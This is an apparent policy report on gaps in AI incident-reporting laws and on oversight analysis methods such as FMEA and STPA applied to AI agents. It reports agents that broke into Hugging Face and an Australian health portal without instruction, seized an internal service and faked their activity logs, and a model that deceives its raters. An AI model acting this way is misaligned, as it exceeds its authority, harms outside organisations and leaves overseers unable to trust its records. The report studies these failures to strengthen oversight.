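Even an inspector with legal powers and expertise cannot act on an incident that nobody has to report. Most of what the public knows about the AI break-ins of 2026 came from companies that chose to disclose them, the affected organisations, or journalists. California and the EU had laws on AI incidents in force at the time, but these did not clearly cover the break-ins.

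### Where reporting duties stop

Every reporting duty is limited to certain products, events and places. Even if each limit is sensible, an incident can fall outside every duty.

Many safety laws apply from the day a product goes on sale, because that is usually when it can first hurt the public. But an AI agent with internet access can hurt outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Arnold and Llerena (*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026) think the Hugging Face break-in is unlikely to be an isolated event, because developers use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

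Other duties apply only after someone has suffered harm. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the US State Department's live website. The model should have filled in a practice form, which had failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications. A law that applies only after harm would not cover this episode, although the same mistake on a live payment form could be expensive.

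Harm can also occur far from the authority that receives the reports. An OpenAI agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. Even if California's law had covered the breach, the report would have gone to an office in California, and Australian officials would have relied on that office to pass it on. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared its early findings before completing its investigation.

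Finally, a law may not cover the company that built or runs the system. New York's law applies to developers of models trained with a very large amount of computing. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) object that computing thresholds cannot account for agents, whose risk depends on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They add that the developer of a freely downloadable model has trouble observing what goes wrong when others run it. They would extend reporting to the whole supply chain, including a benefits agency that runs its own agent.

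### The Hugging Face incident under California law

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers, which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face incident "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

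The text of the law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of them require actual harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage;
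- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury.

None of these happened at Hugging Face. The fourth kind requires no harm, but the model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena considered whether the incident met these conditions. They thought it arguably fell outside such an evaluation, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception, since nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. That condition became easier to meet in late August, when METR and Redwood Research published their findings. Mission Local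 reported that agents in the incident faked parts of their own activity logs. Snow had given the state's view more than two weeks before those findings came out.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to satisfy. The break-in injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. But hundreds of agents had attacked a company without being told to, which could mean that a much worse attack is more likely than people had thought. The law does not define how large an increase in risk is "material". The state's reading is therefore defensible, but a different official could have reached the opposite conclusion.

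Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that the law requires a report only once the developer knows whether a model was deceptive and what its behaviour implies about future risk. A developer often cannot tell until someone has investigated, and the purpose of a report is to start that investigation. The report would also have given the state little information, since it needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement", and whether the incident involved internal use.

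That last item shows that California's lawmakers considered internal use. The largest developers must regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. In this case the obstacle was the threshold for harm and risk, not that OpenAI was testing the models internally.

State officials have defended the threshold. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that the legislature never meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. The governor's spokesperson said the law was "designed to be updated", but the yearly review that begins in January 2027 covers only the definitions of frontier models and developers. Changing what counts as a critical safety incident would take new legislation, which OpenAI requested in August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California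 to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

A high threshold also makes the law hard to enforce. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. If hardly any incidents are reportable, the state cannot tell whether a company that files nothing is obeying the law or ignoring it.

California officials said OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in to the state. But the state has other powers, and on 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The suit blames the break-in on a lack of safeguards, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*.

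### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but its definition of such an incident is essentially the same. Illinois has passed a law with the same deadline and definition as New York's. New York's one advantage is that a new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act, as the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office might use those rules to explain what the definition covers.

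The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI notified the office of the Hugging Face attack, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta think the attack arguably falls outside the definition because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Act also exempts research and testing on a model before its release, so a developer could argue that it does not have to report an incident involving an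 unreleased model.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for reporting | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What triggers the duty | Death, injury or catastrophic harm, or deception of the developer that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Essentially the same as California | A "serious incident", with an unclear threshold |
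| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, if the incident meets the threshold | Yes, if the incident meets the threshold | Disputed for unreleased models |
| Must an independent investigation follow? | No | No | No |

OpenAI's notification gave the AI Office something to follow up. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that by October the office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient and had sent both formal requests for information. According to Uuk, the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have changed since.

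A vague reporting duty can encourage a cautious company to report when in doubt, but can also give a company an excuse not to. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report with the AI Office about a later discovery called the RubyGems incident. The office knew about the incident anyway and was in contact with the company.

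### What investors learn

Companies listed on a US stock exchange must also tell investors about important events. In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) measured how many AI incidents come to light this way. They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports. Of 1,389 incidents dated 2019 to 2026, they matched 307 to one of 21 listed companies that had developed or used the system. They then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after the incident, following a plan they had registered in advance.

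Companies specifically disclosed only four of the 307 incidents in their filings, or 1.3 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). For three more, they disclosed a directly related legal consequence. For 278, the filings had only general language about AI risks, which matched both the technology and the type of harm in just 84 cases. The search found nothing related for the other 22.

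The few substantive disclosures mostly involved large sums or formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million after its home-buying business relied on faulty price forecasts, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its robotaxi company Cruise. The severity of the harm had no detectable effect on disclosure, and only two of the 42 most severe incidents led to a substantive disclosure.

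These figures do not show that companies broke the law. Securities rules require companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an AI error that seriously harms one person may be trivial to the finances of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The sample also leaves out incidents that never reached the press and those involving private companies, which then included OpenAI and Anthropic. Still, disclosure rules meant to protect investors will rarely produce a record of harm to anyone else.

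### GovAI's seven recommendations

In September 2026 the research organisation GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on how to close these gaps. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
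4. require more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever is responsible for it;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons.

Including near misses in reporting rules would make the largest difference to timing. On 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the break-in, and a 15-day deadline on 20 July, a week after it ended. SB 53 gives the emergency office no power to halt a test, so even the faster report would have helped only if an official had understood it and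 persuaded OpenAI to stop the test within three days.

Several other recommendations correspond to specific problems that summer. Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI's repair of the internal service happened to erase the agents' message board, which was evidence. Four developers used the same testing contractor, so a warning from one could have led the others to check their tests. Independent investigations would be the most expensive recommendation, because they would require employing investigators who can read millions of words of agent transcripts. Without them, the developer continues to decide which questions outsiders may ask.

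### The case against reporting everything

A very broad duty to report incidents could overwhelm the receiving office. Anthropic's search of its old transcripts flagged 9.2 million and found only four serious incidents. An official who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need almost 90 working years to review them all.

Nobody proposes a duty that broad, and the law can limit the number of reports without waiting for a disaster. Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report the events most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. Companies could combine less urgent events into periodic reports. For an incident still in progress, they could send a brief notice first and the details later. Making reports less work in these ways would let the law reasonably cover more incidents.

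The legal risk to companies is harder to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. OpenAI published a detailed account in August, and by mid-November it faced a Senate inquiry and two lawsuits. These might have followed anyway, but a lawyer at another developer could easily conclude that writing less down is safer. However, too generous a safe harbour could protect a reckless company from claims by the people it harmed.

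Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems, since deadlines usually run from discovery. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay, but a company in that position could meet a 15-day deadline, because the 15 days would run from late September. A reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, because companies that monitor less will otherwise find less to report.

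Reports may also describe security weaknesses that attackers could use before anyone has fixed them. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law and requires the emergency office to leave sensitive details out of its annual summary. But secrecy could also keep other developers from learning that they have the same weakness. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, calls for timely notice "to the right sets of actors". For example, a software supplier might need the technical details within hours, while the public could wait until the supplier has fixed the fault.

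### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

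The FAA started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and it has since received more than two million.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts with aviation experience read it, may call the reporter for more detail, and then remove anything that could identify the people involved. NASA issues alerts about urgent hazards and publishes a searchable public database. The FAA may not use the report to punish the reporter. If the reporter broke a rule unintentionally and files within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty even if it learns of the violation some other way. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

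NASA's reporting programme succeeded largely because reporters trusted NASA, got something in return for reporting, and could see that experts read the reports and acted on them. It did not have to replace compulsory accident reporting or independent investigation, which already existed. Its main limitation is that people choose what to report, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how often something happens.

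*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) also counts events that could have caused harm as incidents. But copying aviation's system for reporting near misses would be difficult. Removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity, because there are so few frontier developers. An engineer at one of them probably worries more about being fired than about losing a licence, so a regulator's promise not to punish people who report would not be enough. A pilot also usually knows about a near miss, whereas an agent's near miss may be in a transcript that nobody has read.

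### Federal measures in the United States

As of 30 November 2026, no US federal law clearly required companies to report break-ins by AI systems, according to Fischer and Presta. The main federal hacking law is a poor substitute because it requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an agent acted without instructions.

The White House began to build a reporting process in October. Its new task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a way for developers to disclose these incidents. The next day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards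 and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents.

As Hoefer describes them, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if this affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker directed the agent. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. Under the practices, developers should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with, preserve evidence, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system.

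These definitions avoid most of the difficulties with SB 53. The Hugging Face break-in and the compromise that OpenAI found on 5 July would both clearly count, and nobody would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. But developers do not have to follow the practices.

California could make federal guidance on incident reporting binding on some companies. SB 53 allows the state's emergency office to designate such guidance as an alternative to the state's own reporting rules, if the guidance is at least as strict and meets certain other conditions. A developer that chose this route would violate state law if it then failed to follow the guidance. But a developer could keep to California's rules, which define a reportable incident more narrowly.

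In early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals before it, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They were Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act. Each would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act would provide the most access by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. Government evaluators at OpenAI might have learned of the agents' message board in May without anyone having to decide whether it was reportable. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, so they would not apply until the summer of 2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

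## How failure mode and effects analysis is applied to oversight

An organisation can look for weaknesses in its oversight before it switches an agent on, as well as learning about them later from incident reports. Engineers have looked for weaknesses in equipment this way since the 1940s using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which they examine a system part by part. The parts can include a reviewer or an escalation procedure, though the method is better suited to equipment such as pumps.

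### The steps and the scores

The US military published an FMEA procedure in 1949. NASA's contractors used versions of it in the Apollo programme, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s. Hospitals now use it too. According to Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, the concept has hardly changed since 1949. A team typically works through seven steps:

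1. Define the function of each part, such as "the reviewer stops harmful decisions".
2. List the ways the part could fail to do this, which are its failure modes.
3. Write down the effects and likely causes of each failure mode.
4. Note the checks that already exist to prevent or reveal it.
5. Score it for severity, occurrence and detection.
6. Choose remedies for the most urgent failures and name someone to carry out each one.
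7. Score those failures again once the remedies are in place.

Each score runs from 1 to 10. Severity measures how bad the effect would be, and occurrence measures how often the cause is likely to arise. A high detection score means that existing checks would probably miss the failure. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number (RPN) between 1 and 1,000, and traditionally starts with the highest.

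The military standard, as NASA summarises it in a handbook for software engineers, requires a team to work out what else each correction would change and to list the problems it could not correct. A busy team could easily skip these two tasks.

The team also has to decide where the system ends. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, a German car industry paper, makes this part of the first step. The choice matters for oversight because a company that analyses only its own staff will miss failures by its supplier or regulator.

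### A worked example

Suppose a pharmacy company supplies medicines to 300 care homes and uses an AI agent to handle orders. When a medicine is out of stock, the agent chooses a substitute, and a pharmacist must approve the choice before the parcel leaves. The company rents the agent from a supplier, which keeps the logs. The table has one row for each of the six failure modes of oversight. The scores are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

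| Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing check | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility: staff see an odd pattern of substitutions, and each leaves it to the others | Twelve people share the monitoring channel, and nobody owns it | Wrong substitutions continue for days | Weekly meeting | 8 | 5 | 6 | 240 |
| Nominal review: a pharmacist approves a substitute without reading the resident's record | 400 approvals per shift | A resident gets a medicine that reacts dangerously with another | Nurse at the care home | 9 | 7 | 6 | 378 |
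| Late review: a new version of the agent goes live untested | The supplier updates it automatically | A new kind of error reaches many homes | Monthly audit | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Warning without a stop: a pharmacist reports a dangerous fault, and the agent keeps sending parcels | Only the operations director can halt it, and she is asleep | More residents get the wrong medicine | The pharmacist can see parcels leaving | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 |
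| Dependence on the overseen: the auditor's logs leave out the faulty cases | The supplier chooses the logs | A fault goes unreported for months | None | 7 | 4 | 9 | 252 |
| Gap in remit: no authority hears of a near miss | The law requires a report only after an injury | Another company with the same agent repeats the error | Informal contacts in the trade | 8 | 6 | 7 | 336 |

The company decides to fix nominal review and late review first, because it can fix both without anyone else's agreement. It lists equivalent medicines that the agent may substitute without approval, which cuts the approvals from 400 per shift to 60. In an eight-hour shift, a pharmacist then has eight minutes for each approval instead of 72 seconds. The company also plants errors among the 60 to check whether pharmacists are reading the records. To prevent late review, it blocks any version of the agent that its pharmacists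 have not tested.

| Failure mode | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal review | 9 × 7 × 6 = 378 | 9 × 3 × 3 = 81 |
| Late review | 9 × 4 × 8 = 288 | 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 |

The severity scores stay at 9 because a dangerous medicine is just as dangerous as before. To lower them, the company would have to limit what the agent can do, for example by barring it from substituting blood thinners.

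The list of equivalents also creates a new risk, because a mistake in it would reach residents without any pharmacist seeing it. The team needs to add a row for that risk. The lower scores are only forecasts by the people who chose the remedies. If the planted errors show that pharmacists still approve without reading, the occurrence score should go back up.

### What the risk priority number hides

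One failure might score 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, while another scores 4, 5 and 5. Both have a risk priority number of 100, although only the first could kill someone. The scores are ranks, so multiplying them produces a figure with no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily two and a half times as bad.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) calls the method "seriously flawed from a technical perspective" for this and other reasons. The scale has large gaps, since only 120 of the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are products of three scores. Small disagreements over scores can also change the ranking. If the pharmacy's team lowered the occurrence score for nominal review from 7 to 6, its RPN would fall to 324, and the gap in remit would rank first with 336.

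Quality Digest (2020) reports that car makers' older practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. In June 2019 the American industry body, AIAG, announced a joint handbook with its German counterpart that replaced the RPN with an action priority of high, medium or low (AIAG, 2019). Teams look up the priority for each combination of scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. They must act on a high priority or write down a strong justification for not acting, but they don't have to act on a low one.

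In these tables, scores of 10, 2 and 5 give a medium priority, and scores of 4, 5 and 5 give a low one. Barsalou points out that scores of 10, 6 and 2 give a high priority and scores of 2, 6 and 10 give a low one, although both sets have an RPN of 120.

The new tables don't necessarily create more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of scores and found no significant difference between the number of failures with a high or medium priority and the number with an RPN of at least 100. Real failures do not have random scores, so a particular company might see a different result.

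Neither method handles the pharmacy's fourth row well. A warning that does not lead to a stop has the highest severity in the table, but it has the lowest RPN and, under the 2019 tables, the only low priority. It gets a detection score of 2 because the pharmacist notices at once that parcels are still leaving. A factory inspector who notices a cracked part can usually throw it away, but the pharmacist cannot stop the parcels.

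A team that analyses oversight should therefore score whether someone can notice a failure and correct it in time. The row might then get an 8 for detection, which would raise its RPN to 240 and its priority to high. The car industry had a similar problem with faults that occur during driving, and the 2019 handbook covers them in a supplement on "monitoring and system response".

### Probabilities instead of ranks

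Multiplication makes sense if the team multiplies real quantities. Srivastava and Sah (February 2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a formula of this kind for the expected loss from each decision an AI system makes:

expected loss = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) × *E*[*S* | *H*].

*P*(*F*) is the probability that the system fails, and *P*(*H* | *F*, *A*) is the probability that a failure leads to harm, given the level of automation *A*. *E*[*S* | *H*] is the average loss when harm occurs. These terms roughly correspond to occurrence, detection and severity. Srivastava and Sah call the framework Bayesian because an organisation could update its estimate of harm as incidents accumulate, but the formula follows from the ordinary rules of probability.

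Oversight mainly affects the middle term. If a failed decision causes harm exactly when the organisation carries it out, this term is the share of failed decisions that get past the checks. An organisation can estimate that share by planting errors and counting how many the checks miss.

Srivastava and Sah give the example of a lender whose AI system decides 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3 per cent of them, and each failure that takes effect costs $50,000. With little human oversight, 85 per cent of failures take effect, so the lender expects to lose 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000, or $1,275,000 a month. With human review, only 15 per cent take effect, and the expected loss falls to $225,000. Even if the review costs $100,000 a month, the lender is $950,000 a month better off.

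The result depends heavily on the assumption that review stops 85 per cent of failures, which is optimistic given how often reviewers in experiments accept an AI system's errors. If review stopped only 40 per cent, the expected loss would be $900,000 and the net gain $275,000. Below about 22 per cent, review would cost more than it saved.

The formula also assumes that automation does not affect how often the system fails. A company that trusts its agent enough to remove the reviewers may also test it less, in which case the first two terms both rise. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may have happened at the trading firm Knight Capital before its faulty software release in 2012.

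The paper illustrates the formula with the Knight case, which is a weak example. It combines a loss of $440 million, an assumed maximum loss of $500 million and a middle term of 0.9 to calculate that the release had a 98 per cent chance of failing. But the firm lost $440 million on one very bad day, while the formula concerns the average over many releases, most of which presumably went well. With an assumed maximum loss of $1 billion, the same calculation would have given 49 per cent.

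Srivastava and Sah conclude that Knight should have shifted its budget towards controls on deployment, but their figures do not clearly support this. Better oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million, while better testing would have cut it to $45 million. They do not compare the costs of the two.

They leave empirical validation to future research, which they estimate would need more than 500 incidents, at least 75 of them involving systems with little automation. Validation would also require a count of the systems that had no incident, which public databases do not record. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar formula that multiplies the probability of failure by the value at risk, the agent's authority to act, and the number of further steps before someone catches the failure. The book presents it as a conceptual model that has not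 been calibrated against data. Both formulas are useful reminders that a company can reduce harm without improving its model, but companies cannot yet use either one to work out how much oversight they need.

### Failures with a shared cause

An FMEA usually considers one failure at a time and assumes that everything else works. Suppose the pharmacy has three checks on a substitution: a software monitor, the pharmacist, and the nurse who gives the medicine. The team notes in the row for the pharmacist's failure that the nurse would probably catch the error, and in the row for the nurse's failure that the pharmacist would already have caught it. Each row looks tolerable, but no row covers all three checks failing together.

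If each check misses 10 per cent of dangerous substitutions, and the misses are independent, all three together miss 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, of them. But all three might rely on the same record of the resident's medicines. A common-cause failure occurs if that record leaves out a medicine that a hospital prescribed last week, because none of the checks can then detect that the substitute will react with it.

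Suppose a fifth of each check's misses come from out-of-date records, so that all three checks miss the same 2 per cent of dangerous substitutions. Each check misses another 8 per cent independently, so the chance that all three miss is about 0.02 + 0.08³, or 2.05 per cent, which is twenty times the figure for fully independent checks. If the agent chose 50 dangerous substitutes a year, one would reach a resident about once a year instead of once in twenty years.

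Adding a fourth check that uses the same record would lower the figure only to about 2 per cent, while halving the number of out-of-date records would lower it to about 1.1 per cent. The best option would be for the nurse to check against the medicines actually in the resident's cupboard, which would give the company one check that does not depend on the record.

The safeguards on an AI agent can fail together for many reasons. For example, an AI monitor built on the same model as the agent may have the same blind spots. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) describes a slower cause, "correlated control drift". In an AI company, the same policies determine what an agent may do, how closely people review its code and what triggers an alert. Over several months, staff may grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never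 caught anything, and leave the review rules unchanged while the volume of code grows. Each step is reasonable, but staff take all of them under the same pressure to work faster, so every safeguard weakens at once. Carlucci and colleagues derived this pattern from public documents and have not confirmed that it occurs.

Fault trees can represent a shared cause. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed them in the early 1960s for a US missile system. An analyst starts with the accident and works backwards, joining events with AND where all of them must happen and with OR where any one is enough. In the pharmacy example, a resident gets a dangerous medicine if the agent chooses it AND all the checks miss it. The checks all miss it if the record is out of date OR if the monitor, the pharmacist AND the nurse each fail for separate reasons. The diagram now shows the out-of-date record as a single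 event that defeats three safeguards. But a fault tree contains only the causes that someone thought of, and its result is only as accurate as the probabilities the analyst puts in.

### Unsafe control actions and the order to stop

Some accidents happen even though every part works as specified. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander, probably because its landing legs sent a false signal as they unfolded. Engineers expected such signals from the sensors, but nobody had programmed the software to ignore them. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. An FMEA that examined the legs, the sensors and the software one by one could have found nothing broken.

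Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for problems of this kind. The *STPA Handbook* (2018), which she wrote with her colleague John Thomas, describes four steps. First, the analysts decide which losses to prevent and which dangerous states could lead to them. They then draw a control structure, a map of who directs whom and what information comes back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are orders that would be dangerous in a particular situation. Finally, they work out why someone might give such an order, or why people might fail to carry out a safe one.

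Drawing the control structure can be enough to reveal a problem. The pharmacy's operations director is responsible for halting the agent, so she needs to know when its errors become dangerous. If she gets only a monthly report, the diagram will show an arrow for her order to halt the agent but no useful feedback to her.

An order can be unsafe in four ways. For an order to stop the agent, they look like this:

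| Type of unsafe action | At the pharmacy | In the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives the order when it is needed | The director is asleep, and the agent keeps sending parcels | On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| Someone gives the order when stopping does harm | The director halts all parcels over a minor fault, and residents miss their insulin | None of the cases described here |
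| The order comes too early, too late or in the wrong sequence | The director halts the agent after the vans have left | On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs five and a half hours after the alert |
| The stop ends too soon or lasts too long | The director restarts the agent before anyone has found the fault | OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began |

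The last type applies only to actions that continue over time, such as braking, so analysts can easily miss it when they study a stop order. Carlucci and colleagues analyzed an order to "kill" a running copy of an AI model and left this column blank. The blank is correct under the method's rules because killing a program takes only a moment, but it hides the danger of restarting too soon. Analysts can avoid this by defining the action as keeping the agent stopped until the conditions for a restart are met.

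STPA also helps decide how many people should have the authority to stop a system. The *STPA Handbook* notes that if several operators can each abort an operation, they can act quickly without going through a chain of command, but they risk diffusion of responsibility. A single chain makes responsibilities clearer but takes longer. The pharmacy could let any pharmacist stop the agent but only the director restart it, so that stopping is fast and one person is responsible for restarting, the more dangerous decision.

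### Published analyses of AI oversight

Several publications from 2025 and 2026 apply these methods to AI, though few examine the overseers as closely as the system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates FMEA with a model that learns to deceive the people who rate its answers during training. It rates the severity as catastrophic, the occurrence as "low but non-zero" and the chance of detection as extremely low. These ratings illustrate how to fill in the form, but they also show how little the form helps when nobody knows how often a failure occurs.

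*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) uses FMEA to decide which of an agent's failures people should review. It scores each failure for severity, probability and exposure, and sends the two most severe classes to human reviewers. This could relieve overloaded reviewers, but it assumes that they will examine what they receive. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) comes closer to analysing oversight, because its FMEA includes conditions that determine whether an organisation detects and contains a technical failure, such as unclear escalation paths, automation bias and weak control of changes.

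Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) went further, using STPA. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* lists in a table the reasons a human controller might lose control of an AI system, such as the system working much faster than the person. They intend the table as a set of prompts for safety staff. They left managers and regulators out of the detailed analysis, so it covers only the lowest level of oversight. They also warn that no method of this kind can guarantee a complete list.

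Carlucci and colleagues included the higher levels. They modelled a generic AI company whose agents write and change its own software. They used a related method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to compare the safety frameworks that real companies publish with what a working control structure would need, and found about 50 gaps. The frameworks described four important tasks without naming anyone to do them: keeping access rules up to date, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. The frameworks did name someone who could allow a model's temporary use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce its use.

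Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have assigned these tasks to someone without saying so publicly. But later events seem to support the finding about pausing. In July 2026, the month after the paper appeared, it was unclear inside OpenAI who could stop the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

A separate STPA analysis of the same generic company produced about 250 scenarios that might explain an unsafe control action. The researchers reduced these to roughly 30 types, including diffusion of responsibility, automation bias, slow procedures and the normalisation of deviance. One language model generated the scenarios and another sorted them. Both had presumably learned from the safety literature that describes these failures, so the results do not independently confirm that these failure modes matter. The researchers checked the output and present it as a list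 of candidates. They declined to rank the dangers because doing so without operational data "would give a false impression of quantitative grounding".

That restraint fits Leveson's general objection to probabilities, which *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) summarises as the view that the true probability of an accident in a complex system is unknowable. The objection is strong for catastrophic loss of control, which has never happened, but weaker for everyday oversight, where a company can plant errors or hold drills and count the results. The paper leaves open whether the benefits of Leveson's approach will carry over to AI systems.

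The evidence from other industries is mixed. The *STPA Handbook* states that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods found, and many more. The people who wrote it developed and teach STPA, so an outside test is more informative. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied both methods to a system that helps cars avoid collisions and got similar results, but it covered only that one technical system. Any advantage STPA has should be larger where people and organisations interact, but neither source settles whether it is.

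The choice of analysts matters as well as the method. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would have drawn a different control structure from the same documents and listed different hazards. A company with a high-risk agent should therefore have at least two teams work separately before combining their lists, and one team should include the staff who would have to shut the agent down outside working hours.

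## How reviews after an oversight failure find causes

After a failure, an organisation can study how its oversight actually broke down instead of imagining how it might. The quickest explanation is usually that somebody made a mistake, and this is often true. A review becomes useful when it also explains why the mistake was easy to make and why nobody else caught it.

### The steps of a review

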